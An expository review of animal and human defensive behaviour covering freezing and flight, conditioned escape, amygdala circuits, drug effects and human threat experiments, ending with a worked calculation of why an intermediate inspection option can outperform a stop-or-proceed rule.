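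Some researchers have concluded that a frightened animal freezes until something around it changes suddenly, then bursts into flight. The more intense and unfamiliar the change, the stronger the burst. Fanselow and Lester proposed something similar in 1988 to explain how a frozen rat reacts when a predator it has already noticed attacks. This rule makes sense for prey, since an animal that waited to identify the cause of a sudden change might be caught.

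The same experiments also provide some evidence against a purely nonassociative explanation. In the third experiment, mice that heard the noise just before each shock darted more during training than mice that received the noises and shocks at separate times. In the fourth, among mice already used to the noise, those that then received it with shock darted more at the test than those that received shocks alone. The extra movement came mostly in the later part of the noise. Trott and colleagues argue that this later movement is a different behavior, a slower run to a corner where the mouse then freezes, and therefore belongs to post-encounter defense. This explanation is reasonable because rodents prefer to freeze against a wall, but it makes the definition of flight depend partly on where the animal ends up.

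### Evidence that some flight is learned

Rats gave a different result in *Behavioral and brain mechanisms mediating conditioned flight behavior in rats* (Totty, Warren and colleagues, 2021). Some rats received a shock immediately after the tone and noise, and others received it 60 seconds later. In testing, only the rats shocked immediately after the sounds became markedly more active at the noise. In another experiment, some rats received the same number of shocks without any sounds, then heard the tone and noise in a chamber where they had also received shocks. Trott's rule predicts that these frightened rats would flee, but they did so much less than rats that had learned to associate the sounds with shock.

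Fear of the place also mattered. Rats trained with the sounds in one chamber fled from the noise in a second chamber if they had also been shocked there, but not if they had only spent time there. Rats fled less from the noise in the training chamber after 45 minutes there without shocks, which gave them a chance to lose their fear of it. Totty and colleagues think that fear of the sound, fear of the place and the natural unpleasantness of white noise add up, and that a rat switches from freezing to flight when the total is high enough.

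Trott and colleagues offered several replies. Totty's rats had heard the sounds four times before training, so the noise was no longer new. The tone before the noise may have dampened the startle, as a preceding sound often does. Animals also get used to a sound more slowly when it is paired with something important, so the paired rats may have kept a startle that the other rats had lost. These replies could explain the results without a learned flight response, but in making them Trott and colleagues concede that the pairing made a difference.

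The two laboratories were also measuring different things. Trott and colleagues counted a dart when a mouse moved faster than 22.9 centimeters a second, a speed that mice exceeded only 0.5 percent of the time before any sounds or shocks. Totty's rats seldom darted, and although about 60 percent of them jumped at least once on the last day of training, few did so repeatedly. The researchers therefore relied on a drop in freezing and on a flight ratio,

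(*N* − *T*) ÷ (*N* + *T*)

where *N* is the rat's movement during the noise and *T* its movement during the tone. A rat that moves nine times as much during the noise scores 0.8. If it was almost motionless during the tone, it could reach that score by walking. Some of what Totty and colleagues called flight-like behavior may have been a rat that stopped freezing and moved to a better spot.

Le, Hereford and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions of associative and non-associative learning to the dynamics of defensive ethograms*, avoided this problem by counting jumps and darts separately. The study, from Fadok's laboratory, used 92 mice in five groups. On the second day of training, mice that received a shock straight after the tone and noise jumped and darted throughout the noise. Mice that received the sounds and shocks at unrelated times rarely did either, and their few jumps came as the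 noise began.

The jumps were spread over ten seconds, so they are hard to explain as a startle at the start of the noise. The noise came in ten half-second bursts, one each second, and each burst could have startled the mice. But mice in the unpaired group heard the same bursts in the same chamber, received as many shocks, and seldom jumped.

When Le and colleagues then played the sounds without shocks, the paired mice jumped at the noise during the first few trials. By about the seventh trial they had stopped jumping, were darting more, and had begun to freeze at the noise. Mice trained with shocks alone jumped only twice in the first four trials but kept darting throughout the session. Le and colleagues conclude that jumping is mostly learned, while darting is partly learned and partly due to heightened reactivity caused by the shocks. The unpaired and shock-only mice also rattled their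 tails more than the paired mice did, mainly during the tone. Le and colleagues suggest that mice do this when danger is possible but they cannot tell when it will come.

A plain tone can also set off flight if it is loud enough. In *Multiple factors contribute to flight behaviors during fear conditioning*, Furuyama, Imayoshi and colleagues (2023) trained male mice with a 20-second tone at either 75 or 95 decibels. Mice fled far more from the loud tone, and the strength of the shock made little difference. The tone's current loudness mattered more than its loudness in training. Mice trained with the soft tone fled when they first heard the loud one, while mice trained with the loud tone did not flee from the soft one.

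So far this resembles Trott's rule, but Furuyama and colleagues also found that the response is partly learned. At the first test tone, mice trained with the tone and shock together moved more than mice given only shocks, and a larger share of their jumps came while the tone was on. Ten pairings spread over two days produced more flight than ten on one day. The researchers describe the behavior as a mixture of a natural reaction that fear strengthens and a response that develops with training.

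These results conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Fadok, Totty, Le, Furuyama and their colleagues all played the animals the sounds before training. Trott and colleagues did this only in their fourth experiment, and there too, pairing the sound with shock increased darting. An unfamiliar noise seems able to trigger flight in a frightened animal even if the noise has never been paired with shock. Once the animal is used to the noise, it flees more if the noise has been paired with shock.

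The substrain of mouse may matter as well. Trott used C57BL/6N mice, which several studies describe as more anxious than the C57BL/6J mice that Le and Furuyama used. Furuyama and colleagues suggest that the more anxious mice were already as frightened as they could be, so pairing could not frighten them further.

The sex difference in darting has held up less well. Trott, Totty and their colleagues found no consistent difference between males and females in flight. Trott and colleagues wondered whether Gruene's female rats had been stressed by the extra handling involved in checking their reproductive cycles, but a later experiment without those checks again found more darting in females. Most rats in those experiments never darted, whereas every mouse in Trott's study darted at least once. Female rats may be more likely than males to dart at a tone even if there is no similar sex difference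 in mice or in responses to white noise.

### Does the nearness of the shock matter?

On the predatory imminence continuum, a threat can be close in time as well as in space. Fadok's mice might have fled from the noise because it came immediately before the shock, and frozen at the tone because the shock was still ten seconds away. If so, playing the noise first and the tone second should reverse the behavior. Hersman and colleagues (2020) and Dong and colleagues (2019) tried this in mice and got opposite results, according to Matarazzo di Licosa and colleagues. Totty and Le included similar groups.

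| Researchers | Animals | Sounds, in order, before the shock | Which sound set off flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Mice | Noise, tone | The tone |
| Hersman and colleagues | Mice | Noise, tone | The noise, but less than in the usual order |
| Totty and colleagues | Rats | Noise, tone | The noise |
| Le and colleagues | Mice | Noise, tone | Neither; the mice froze at the tone |

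Hersman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the use of different mouse strains. Le's result suggests that a mouse may need both a harsh sound and a shock immediately after it to flee, but the group had only ten mice.

White noise is a poor tool for this test because mice find it more arousing than a pure tone. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, replaced it with a second tone. Before each shock, male mice heard a 4-kilohertz tone and then a 400-hertz tone, both at 75 decibels. By the second day of training, they froze more at the first tone and ran and jumped more at the second. When the researchers swapped the tones, the mice again fled more at whichever tone came just before the shock. In a larger set of 34 mice, speed peaked sooner after the second sound than after the first, and sooner still after the shock.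 Each peak was higher than the one before.

Ge and colleagues attribute the pattern to the approach of the threat. They rule out a reaction to the change of tone because the mice did not flee when they heard the same change before training. Under Trott's rule, however, a sudden change triggers flight only in an animal that is already afraid, and before training the mice had no reason to be afraid. After training, the change to the second tone always came when the first tone had already frightened the mouse. A group that received shocks alone, or shocks at times unrelated to the tones, would have separated the two explanations, but Ge and colleagues do not describe one. Mice also hear best at around 12 to 16 kilohertz, so they may barely have heard the 400-hertz tone.

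Fanselow and his colleagues had already tested the effect of time more directly. In feeding and sexual behavior, a short signal before the reward tends to bring out behavior from the final stage, and a long signal behavior from earlier stages. The researchers therefore expected that a ten-second signal for shock would make animals burst into activity and that a three-minute signal would make them freeze. Both signals made them freeze, the short one more than the long one.

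The researchers offered two explanations for why defense differs from feeding. A hungry animal benefits from reaching the final stage, eating, while a prey animal benefits from avoiding its own final stage, being caught. An animal also eats many times but seldom survives many attacks by a predator, so it has little opportunity, or use, for learning exactly when one will strike. Both explanations are sensible, but the researchers reached them after their prediction had failed. A shorter time before the shock made the animals freeze more, but it did not move them into a different mode.

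The failure is awkward for a theory that defines imminence partly by time. It can be reconciled with Ge's result if the abrupt change between two successive sounds is what matters, because a single tone has no such change after it starts. Sudden change, rather than the expected time of the attack, would then trigger flight in these experiments.

### Stress and the three modes

A theory that places all defenses on one continuum suggests that a frightening experience should shift an animal along it, strengthening every defense. Hoffman and colleagues tested this on 16 mice. One group received ten unpredictable shocks in an hour, and the other spent the hour in the same chamber without shocks. Over the next four days, the researchers tested each mouse for all three defensive modes, in order of rising imminence.

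Stress had a slight effect on precautions and a much clearer effect on freezing. The stressed mice were slower to explore a dark box, but only in the second minute. When a lamp lit one end, they spent no more time at the dark end than the unstressed mice. A day after a single shock in a new chamber, the stressed mice froze more than the unstressed ones, although both groups had frozen equally little before that shock.

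For the final test, the mice returned to the chamber of the first day and heard white noise 16 times. The stressed mice froze between the noises and burst into movement when each one began, while the others reacted little. The researchers measured this partly with a peak activity ratio, which is the mouse's largest movement during the noise divided by the sum of that movement and its largest movement just before. Mice that were frozen beforehand score high on this ratio even if they then move only modestly. But the stressed mice also ran faster during the first two seconds of the noise, so the ratio's bias does not explain the whole difference. The number of darts did not differ between the groups.

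The last test also took place in a chamber where only the stressed mice had received shocks. Hoffman and colleagues chose this chamber to compare a change from freezing to flight with a change from exploration to freezing. Because only the stressed mice had a reason to fear it, the result supports the sudden-change rule better than it supports a general shift in defense.

When every mouse received the single shock in the new chamber, the stressed mice reacted less vigorously than the others. This does not fit a general shift. Reacting to a shock is circa-strike defense, so earlier stress had strengthened the mice's freezing but weakened their response to contact.

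### Circuits for freezing and flight

In the usual account of learned fear, the central nucleus of the amygdala makes an animal freeze by sending signals to the ventral (lower) part of the periaqueductal gray. Totty and colleagues note that stimulating this part produces freezing, while stimulating the dorsal (upper) part can produce either flight or freezing. The dorsal part also receives signals from the superior colliculus, and an expanding disc drives a mouse past its threshold for escape by this route. The pathways for freezing and flight therefore reach neighboring parts of the same structure.

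Fadok and colleagues found that the two defenses may compete earlier in the pathway, in the central amygdala. This region contains several kinds of inhibitory neuron, which quiet the cells they connect to. One kind contains corticotropin-releasing factor, a molecule involved in stress, and another contains somatostatin. In the experiments, as summarized by Matarazzo di Licosa and colleagues, the corticotropin-releasing neurons became more active when the mice fled, and most of the somatostatin neurons became more active when the mice froze. Silencing the corticotropin-releasing neurons abolished flight from the noise. Exciting them during the tone reduced freezing and produced more active behavior, and exciting the somatostatin neurons during the noise had the opposite effect. Recordings also indicated that the two kinds of neuron inhibit each other.

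Mutual inhibition between freezing neurons and flight neurons can turn a smooth rise in danger into an abrupt change of behavior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each set's activity equals its own input minus twice the other set's activity, and cannot fall below zero. The freezing neurons receive a steady input of 10. The input to the flight neurons rises with danger, but they stay silent until it passes 20, because inhibition from the freezing neurons reduces it by 20. Once the flight neurons start to fire, they inhibit the freezing neurons, which lets the flight neurons fire more, and freezing soon stops.

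Once the flight neurons are active, they suppress the freezing neurons, and the circuit switches back to freezing only when the input to the flight neurons drops below 5. An animal wired like this would keep running for a while at a level of danger too low to have made it start.

Fear of the surroundings also affects whether an animal freezes or flees. Totty and colleagues injected muscimol, which silences neurons, into either the central amygdala or the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a connected area that helps sustain fear of a place. Rats with either area silenced froze less before the sounds began and were less likely to flee when the noise came. Those with a silenced central amygdala also froze little during the tone. The researchers suggest that signals about the place and the sound could combine in the amygdala or the periaqueductal gray, but they did not test which.

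Silencing the amygdala did not change how often mice ran from an expanding disc. A disc can make a mouse run in a place it has no reason to fear, but a moderately loud noise sets off flight only if the mouse is already afraid, and silencing the amygdala removes much of that fear.

Ge and colleagues looked for part of the mechanism further forward in the brain, in the striatum, which helps start movements. They used light to activate striatal cells that promote movement and receive signals from the prefrontal cortex. The six mice tested reached top speed sooner after the second tone but did not run any faster. Activating a different type of striatal cell with the same input had no effect. The paper's title describes this circuit as switching between defenses, but the experiment shows only that activating it makes a mouse reach top speed earlier, not that it determines whether the mouse freezes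 or flees.

### What drugs change

Drug tests in rodents also suggest that the defenses have at least partly separate controls. The Blanchards and Guy Griebel concluded from such tests in 2001 that benzodiazepines, a class of drugs that reduce anxiety, alter risk assessment and defensive threat and attack but not flight. Drugs that reduce panic do alter flight. If one quantity in the brain set the strength of every defense, a drug that lowered it should affect them all.

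Furuyama and colleagues gave mice diazepam (Valium), a benzodiazepine, before each training and test session. These mice jumped and moved less at the loud tone than mice given salt water, and they froze more. The drug did not seem to work simply by making the mice sluggish. In an elevated plus maze, mice given the same dose spent 28 percent of their time in the open arms, compared with 4.5 percent for untreated mice, and covered at least as much ground. But the maze test had only four mice per group, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated doses might have had a stronger sedative effect.

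The two findings may concern different kinds of flight. An approaching attacker can make an animal run whether or not it was already afraid. A mouse bolts at a tone because it is already afraid, so a drug that calms it removes one of the conditions for the response. Diazepam was also present during training, so it could have weakened what the mice learned about the chamber.

The increase in freezing is the more surprising result, because diazepam usually reduces freezing. Furuyama and colleagues suggest that the untreated mice were so frightened that they had passed from freezing into flight, and that diazepam lowered their fear to a level at which mice freeze. This effect would be expected if freezing and flight lie on a single scale, with freezing lower down.

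### A dial or a set of switches

The diazepam result suggests that defensive behavior changes gradually, and so does the shift in Le's mice from jumping to darting and freezing as the sounds lost their meaning. Stimulus intensity has a similar effect. In Trott's experiments, darts at the noise tended to be faster than darts at the tone, and reactions to shock were faster still, although the ranges overlapped. Hersman and colleagues played mice a tone that grew louder by 5 decibels on each trial, from 55 to 105. The mice mostly froze below 85 decibels and began to flee above 90.

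The mutual inhibition in the amygdala and the abrupt burst at the start of a noise look more like switches. Group averages cannot show whether the change from freezing to flight is abrupt or gradual. If each mouse switches at a precise loudness that differs from mouse to mouse, the group's average will still rise smoothly. Researchers would have to look at single animals, trial by trial.

No single measure of danger predicts the switch from freezing to flight, whether the change is gradual or abrupt. A frightened mouse flees from a noise that has never come before a shock, but freezes at a tone that has always come ten seconds before one. Fear seems to build up slowly from what the animal has learned about a place and a sound, and it sets how readily a sudden event triggers a response.

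It also accommodates both sides of the original dispute. Learning can increase the fear that flight depends on and keep a familiar noise from losing its effect, even if the burst itself is unlearned.

Repeating Hersman's loudness test with the tones in descending as well as ascending order would help show how the switch works. If freezing and flight neurons inhibit each other, a mouse that has begun to flee should keep fleeing at levels where it froze during the ascending series. The researchers would need to compare it with mice that heard only the descending series, because a mouse that has already heard ten tones is harder to startle with the eleventh.

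## Graded defense in people

Exposing volunteers to a real predator would be unethical, so researchers study human defense indirectly. Some ask people what they would do in a dangerous situation. Others have volunteers play computer games in which a mistake brings an electric shock, and record their brain activity, heart rate or posture as the danger approaches. The questions cover every kind of defense, but the people answering them are in no danger. The games put players in mild danger but usually let them do little except press a button.

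### What people say they would do

The Blanchards and their colleagues started this line of research. In *Human defensive behaviors to threat scenarios* (2001), 160 students read 12 descriptions of a threat from another person and chose their main response to each. The descriptions differed in five features that influence how rodents defend themselves: how great, how ambiguous, and how distant the threat was, whether escape was possible, and whether there was a place to hide.

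The researchers predicted from animal studies which features of the scenarios would go with which responses. For example, they expected people to attack when a threat is close, investigate when it is ambiguous, and hide when there is a hiding place. Eight of the predictions held, two had weak support and three failed. The researchers found only one significant correlation that they had not predicted. Twelve scenarios are few for this kind of test, since a correlation across them has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

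Men and women gave similar answers, except that women often chose to yell, scream or call for help and men rarely did. When the researchers counted these responses together with attacking, men's and women's choices correlated at 0.96. A rat cries out and attacks when a predator is close, so men and women may have been choosing different forms of the same defense.

Researchers in Brazil and Wales found similar patterns with the same scenarios, and *Translating dynamic defense patterns from rodents to people* reports that four further scenario studies largely replicated the original. In *Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios*, Harrison, Ahn and Adolphs (2015) gave 85 American adults 29 scenarios covering a wider range of dangers, including a bear 50 yards away, a hurricane due in ten minutes, a hand grabbing the reader's arm outside an empty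 building, and a co-worker spreading rumors. A separate group rated each scenario on ten features, such as immediacy and escapability.

People again tended to choose attacking or screaming when a threat was close and immediate, and hiding or investigating when it was ambiguous or they could get away. When the threat was an animal or a natural disaster, though, they mostly chose to run, but chose to investigate or hide if it was quite close and to freeze if it was extremely close. A rat that cannot escape does roughly the reverse, freezing at a distance and bursting into action near contact. Some people may have been repeating advice they had heard, such as not to run from a bear.

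Harrison and colleagues then arranged the features into a decision tree that predicted the most popular response to every scenario, both in the original group and in 22 new people. However, they chose the branches partly by judgment after seeing the first group's answers, and the new people answered the same 29 scenarios. The result shows that two groups of Americans agreed, but the tree might fail on threats outside those scenarios.

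All these studies record what people think they would do. A student who chooses to attack may be describing what seems sensible or brave, and people who have never been attacked have little to base a prediction on. The match with rodents could therefore reflect a shared system of defense, or just people's judgment that hiding is a good idea when there is somewhere to hide.

### Choosing in a virtual city

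People have less time to think about their answer when they face a virtual attacker. In Maithani and Asthana (2026), *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, 39 people walked through a virtual city on a desktop screen, looking for a box. On most trials, a man ran at them throwing punches, and they had seven seconds to press one key to fight or another to flee. He appeared near or far, and the participant was at the open or closed end of a lane.

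People chose to fight in about 70 percent of their responses, and neither the attacker's distance nor the possibility of escape significantly affected that choice. The predatory imminence continuum predicts more fighting when the attacker is near and there is no way out. People did respond faster when the danger was greater, taking an average of 1.58 seconds when the attacker was near and they could not escape, compared with 2.05 seconds when he was far away and they could.

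However, the experiment was a weak test of the prediction. The trial ended as soon as the player pressed a key, so fighting carried no risk of injury. The players rated escape as almost equally possible in the open and closed lanes, which suggests that many had not noticed the difference. They had no option to freeze, and 31 of the 39 were men.

Maithani and Asthana also recorded electrical activity from the front of the scalp and could use the recordings of 29 players. The brain response they had planned to measure did not differ between conditions. A later search found a difference at one of eight electrodes, but they did not correct for the eight comparisons. If the electrodes were independent, luck would produce at least one such result one time in three, so they treat the difference as only descriptive.

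### Chased in a brain scanner

In a 2007 study by the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs and colleagues, volunteers in a brain scanner played a game in which they fled through a maze from a virtual predator that could catch them and cause them pain. As the predator drew closer, activity shifted from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain, which also helps control defense in rodents. The shift was greater when the players expected more pain.

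In *From Threat to Fear* (2009), Mobbs and colleagues separated the detection of a predator from the chase and used predators with either a high or a low probability of catching the player. Detection increased activity in forebrain areas, including the hippocampus and amygdala, while the chase increased it in the midbrain and the middle of the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these last two areas also became more closely linked during the chase, and their links with the amygdala and hippocampus weakened.

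This fits the idea that a distant threat leaves time to evaluate it, while an imminent one requires a fast response from older parts of the brain. But players waited during detection and moved during the chase, so some of the shift could come from movement. Comparing likely with unlikely capture avoids this problem, because the players were fleeing in both cases. That comparison showed a difference in the front part of the anterior cingulate, which is in the forebrain.

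The players' movement errors are better evidence of the midbrain's involvement. Players who reported more panic when capture was likely also made more of these errors, and the errors correlated with midbrain activity. Fast defensive movements can therefore be less accurate.

### Standing still

People seldom freeze as completely as rats, so researchers look for smaller signs of freezing. They measure how much volunteers sway while standing on a platform and whether their hearts slow. *Translating dynamic defense patterns from rodents to people* describes experiments in which people swayed less when they saw a photograph of a gun pointing at them, but more from side to side when the gun pointed away. The researchers interpreted the first photograph as an inescapable threat, the second as an escapable one, and the extra swaying as an attempt to flee.

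Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026), in *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*, tested whether knowing when a threat will arrive affects freezing. They recruited 235 adults and analyzed body sway in 207 and heart rate in 184. Each trial began with a blinking dot that lasted up to nine seconds. A yellow dot meant safety, and a black or blue dot meant a possible attacker. The black dot blinked faster as the moment approached, while the blue dot blinked steadily. A figure then appeared and drew either a gun or a phone. Volunteers had to press a button quickly if it was a gun and hold back if it was a phone. With one of the figures, a mistake or a slow response brought a shock.

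Volunteers swayed less when an attacker might appear than when they were safe, and the difference grew as that moment approached. The steady dot and the quickening dot reduced sway equally. Koppold and colleagues suggest that people under threat may enter a general state of readiness without adjusting it to the timing of the danger. They acknowledge that volunteers could have learned the timing of the steady dot. Every trial lasted three, six or nine seconds, and 80 percent lasted nine, so anyone still waiting after six seconds could have known when the figure would appear.

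The threat of shock made the volunteers press the button about a hundredth of a second sooner but less accurately. When the figure drew a phone, they correctly held back 84 percent of the time if that figure could bring a shock and 97 percent of the time if it could not. Preparing to act against a danger also makes it harder to hold back when the danger turns out to be false.

Earlier experiments on human freezing disagree. Under threat, some found less sway and others found no difference, while some found a slower heart rate and at least one found a faster one. Koppold and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to researchers defining freezing differently, as a change that grows with time, a difference between threat and safety, or a threat-safety difference that grows with time. In their own data, sway met all three definitions but heart rate met only the first two, so whether heart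 rate showed freezing depends on the definition.

### Still because there is something to do

Rats usually freeze when they cannot escape, but people in many laboratory tasks hold still most when they can do something about the threat. In *Acting upon threat*, Teigeler, Stegmann and Gamer (2026) varied the chance to act separately from the strength of the threat. They showed 48 people a cue and then a landscape or similar picture for eight seconds. The cue indicated whether a shock at the end would be painful or only unpleasant, and whether participants could avoid it by pressing the space bar quickly enough. Participants did so on a little over a third of the trials.

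| Measure while waiting | Effect of being able to avoid the shock | Effect of a stronger shock |
|---|---|---|
| Position of gaze | Closer to the center of the picture | None |
| Length of each look | Longer | Longer, but only if the shock was avoidable |
| Pupils | Wider | Wider |
| Heart rate | Rose, then fell | Slower near the end, if the shock was inevitable |
| Skin conductance (sweating) | None | Higher |
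| Alpha rhythm in the brain, which weakens with visual attention | Weaker | Weaker, but only briefly after the cue |

Overall, the chance to act made more difference than the strength of the shock. People responded faster on trials in which their hearts had slowed more, as one would expect if the slowing helps them prepare. However, hearts also slow before a shot in golf, archery and darts, so a slowing heart is not a specific sign of fear. The two shocks may have been too similar, because people disliked even the weaker one and got used to both over 160 trials.

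Teigeler and colleagues cite an earlier game in which people swayed less and their hearts slowed when they had a weapon, but not when they were helpless. This seems to contradict the experiments with gun photographs, where people held still when they could not escape. But the experiments involve different actions. Running away from a gun requires moving the whole body, while pressing a button at the right moment requires waiting and watching. Stillness may be preparation in the game and a last resort in front of the gun. However, Koppold and colleagues point out that many experiments have found less sway when people merely look at unpleasant pictures, with nothing to prepare for.

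Stegmann and Gamer (2026), in *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention*, tested whether holding still, which may help people take in information, also helps them remember what they see. Sixty people saw faces while waiting for an avoidable shock, an inevitable shock or no shock. Before an avoidable shock, their hearts slowed and they kept their eyes near the center of the face. These responses were not associated with better memory for the faces in a surprise test about 20 minutes later. People remembered more when they had looked around more. The stillness seems to narrow attention to the signal for action and reduce exploration of the surroundings.

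### Risk assessment after dark

People in the scenario studies often chose to investigate an ambiguous threat, but few experiments measure how they do it. Spangler and colleagues measured this indirectly, using how much the heart slowed when people looked at a threatening picture, as a measure of attention, and how cautiously they gambled afterward. They expected more slowing and more caution at night, when predators are harder to see. They randomly assigned volunteers to a daytime or an evening session in the same lit, curtained room and analyzed the results of 87. The pictures showed neutral scenes, dangers of injury such as weapons, or dangers of infection such as a person sneezing. After each picture, volunteers could keep a sum of money or risk it for more.

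At night, people's hearts kept slowing in response to the infection pictures, but by day they did not. Those whose hearts slowed more at night were more likely to report raised anxiety. Injury pictures, which are closer to the threat of a predator, had no such effect, and people did not gamble more cautiously at night. Spangler and colleagues suggest that infection is the more ambiguous danger because germs are invisible. This would fit the Blanchards' view that ambiguity triggers risk assessment, but the researchers had predicted an effect for both kinds of threat. Neither measure involves inspection, since the volunteers could not go and find out whether a danger was real.

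### Anxiety, fear and panic

Fanselow and his colleagues match pre-encounter defense to human anxiety, post-encounter defense to fear and circa-strike defense to panic. For example, a person who avoids a street because of what might happen there is taking precautions, while someone in a panic attack reacts as if the danger had already arrived. Many psychologists similarly reserve "fear" for a threat that is close and definite and "anxiety" for one that is remote or vague.

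According to *The ecology of human fear*, McNaughton and Corr instead link anxiety to approaching a possible threat and fear or panic to avoiding one. On this account, if two people hear a noise downstairs, the one who goes to look is anxious and the one who climbs out of the window is afraid, even though both are equally close to it. Caroline Blanchard adds that rumination, in which a person keeps going over the same worries, can be seen as risk assessment that never succeeds. This may explain why anxiety lasts, since the person never gets the evidence that would end it.

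The US National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria, which describe disorders in terms of measurable functions, distinguish responses to potential, acute and sustained threat. Fanselow argued in 2022 that sustained threat does not fit the continuum, because "sustained" describes how long a danger lasts, and a long-lasting danger can be remote or close. Long exposure may instead change how strongly an animal responds at a given level of danger, as when mice that had received ten shocks froze more in a new place.

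Another objection to matching modes to emotions is that nobody knows what a rat feels. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that researchers' use of "fear" for both conscious feelings and defensive reactions hampers the study of both. He recommends calling the reactions "threat-induced defensive reactions" and studying feelings separately. On his view, a drug that stops rats from freezing might leave a patient just as afraid.

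Fanselow replies that a single fear system produces the feelings, the behavior and the bodily changes, so freezing is evidence of fear just as a person's report is. The human experiments can be used to argue for either side. In the pursuit game, people who reported more panic also made more movement errors, as expected if both came from the same state. In the experiment with blinking dots, people rated the dot that blinked faster and faster as slightly more threatening than the steady one, but their bodies swayed equally little for both. This mismatch does not refute Fanselow, because a single system could produce it if each effect had its own threshold. It does show that sway cannot be used to measure what people say they feel.

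Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, go further than LeDoux and argue that terms such as "emotion" and "attention" do not match how the brain is organized. They say researchers use such terms circularly, defining emotional processing by the brain areas involved and then calling an area emotional because it is involved in fear. Matching defensive modes to emotions risks the same circularity if the only evidence that a rat is anxious is that it is in pre-encounter defense. The prediction that a rat will freeze when it detects a cat does not depend on matching modes to emotions, because it concerns only the rat's behavior.

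## Why graded caution can beat a stop-or-proceed rule

Animals and people have a range of defenses, but that alone does not prove the range improves their decisions. We can use a small calculation to compare an agent that has an intermediate response with one that can only stop or proceed.

A mouse in its burrow could cross open ground to reach food, but an owl is waiting outside with probability *p*. The mouse loses 100 if it meets the owl and 10, the value of the food, if it stays in the burrow. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a machine that has to choose between halting and carrying on.

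### Looking before crossing

A mouse with a stop-or-proceed rule compares the 10 it always loses by staying with the 100*p* it loses on average by crossing. These losses are equal when the probability *p* is 0.1, so the mouse should cross when *p* is lower and stay when it is higher. In the economic account of escape, an animal weighs danger against food in the same way.

Now suppose the mouse can also inspect, by looking out of the tunnel before it decides. The look costs 1 in time and effort and always reveals whether the owl is there. If it is, the look also exposes the mouse to 5 percent of the harm, an average loss of 5. A mouse that finds no owl has lost 1 and goes to eat. A mouse that finds one has lost 1 for the look, 5 for the exposure and 10 for the food, or 16 in all. Its average loss is therefore

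(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 16 = 1 + 15*p*

| Probability of an owl | Average loss from crossing | Loss from staying | Average loss from looking first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 | Cross |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 1.75 | Look |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | Look |
| 0.3 | 30 | 10 | 5.5 | Look |
| 0.8 | 80 | 10 | 13 | Stay |

Looking is the best option when *p* is between about 0.012 and 0.6. Below that range, an owl is too unlikely to be worth checking for. Above it, looking would probably just confirm that the owl is there, and the mouse would have exposed itself without any benefit.

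The value of inspection is how much it improves on the better of the other two options. This value is greatest at *p* = 0.1, where the mouse loses 10 whether it stops or proceeds, but 2.5 if it inspects. This fits McNaughton and Corr's proposal that animals investigate when their tendencies to approach and withdraw are about equally strong, because that is when information is worth most.

Inspection also makes the mouse less dependent on a good estimate of the danger. Suppose the mouse thinks *p* is 0.05 when it is really 0.3. With only two options, it crosses and loses 30 on average. With inspection as a third option, it inspects first and loses 5.5 on average. Any estimate from 0.012 to 0.6, a fiftyfold range, leads it to inspect first.

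The mouse still has to know roughly how dangerous looking is. If looking exposed it to 80 percent of the harm but it believed the figure was 5 percent, then at *p* = 0.3 it would look and lose 28, nearly three times what it would lose by staying. An extra option can hurt an agent only if the agent misjudges its options, because an agent that judges them correctly can ignore the extra one.

### Imperfect looks and hidden dangers

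Real inspections miss things. If each look had only a half chance of revealing an owl that was there, a mouse that looked once and then decided would lose 1 + 60*p* on average. At *p* = 0.1, that is 7, which is still better than 10. The mouse can also look again. The probability of an owl falls to 0.053 after one look that finds nothing, 0.027 after two and 0.014 after three. Another look reduces the average loss only while the probability is above 0.025, so the mouse should look up to three times and cross if it finds no owl. Its average loss is then about 5.9.

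This policy resembles the rats' repeated looks from their burrows after a cat appeared. Like the earlier calculation about those rats, it assumes each look is independent of the last.

An intermediate response can help even when a danger gives no warning, as in the closed economy, where shocks came at random and a rat had nothing to inspect. Suppose the mouse can keep close to cover as it crosses, which adds 2 to its loss through extra effort but halves the harm. Its average loss is then 2 + 50*p*, which is lower than for crossing normally or staying when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.16. At *p* = 0.1, it loses 7 instead of 10. The rats that ate fewer, larger meals made a similar trade-off.

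In this example, the precaution helps over a much narrower range than a reliable look does. The mouse loses something by taking the precaution whether or not an owl is there, and if one is there, the mouse still suffers half the harm. After a reliable look, it gives up the food only if an owl is there.

Volunteers in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict* chose among the same three kinds of option. They faced gambles that might involve a "bomb", and they could accept a gamble, reject it or explore first. The researchers calculated a value for each option on every trial and converted the values into choice probabilities, so that a better option was more likely to be chosen but never certain to be. Their best model explained the choices well, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.64 (zero would mean that it did no better than a basic model without those values).

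The researchers chose that model after seeing participants' choices, from a family of candidates that allowed for errors such as misjudging the threat or overweighting losses. The result is good evidence that people's choices follow the values of all three options, but a simpler rule of thumb could produce the same pattern.

### Why the choice narrows close to contact

Looking becomes more dangerous as the owl gets closer. The next table varies only the exposure, the share of the harm that the mouse risks by looking when an owl is there.

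| Exposure while looking | Range of *p* in which looking is best | Average loss from looking at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.012 to 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.014 to 0.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.025 to 0.15 | 7 |
| 80% | None | 10 |

As exposure rises, the range shrinks from both ends, but mostly from the top. The last value of *p* at which looking can still help is 0.1, where the other two options are equally bad. With an exposure of *e*, looking costs 2 + 10*e* there, which reaches 10 when *e* is 0.8. At an exposure of 80 percent or more, looking is never better than both other options, so the mouse is back to choosing between those two.

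Animals also use a narrower range of responses when a predator is close. In *Space, Time, and Fear*, Mobbs and colleagues (2020) argue that this is because a near threat limits an animal to a few reflexive, short-sighted actions, while a distant threat lets it process more information and plan. They add that an animal in safety can plan ahead to prepare the fast reactions it will need later.

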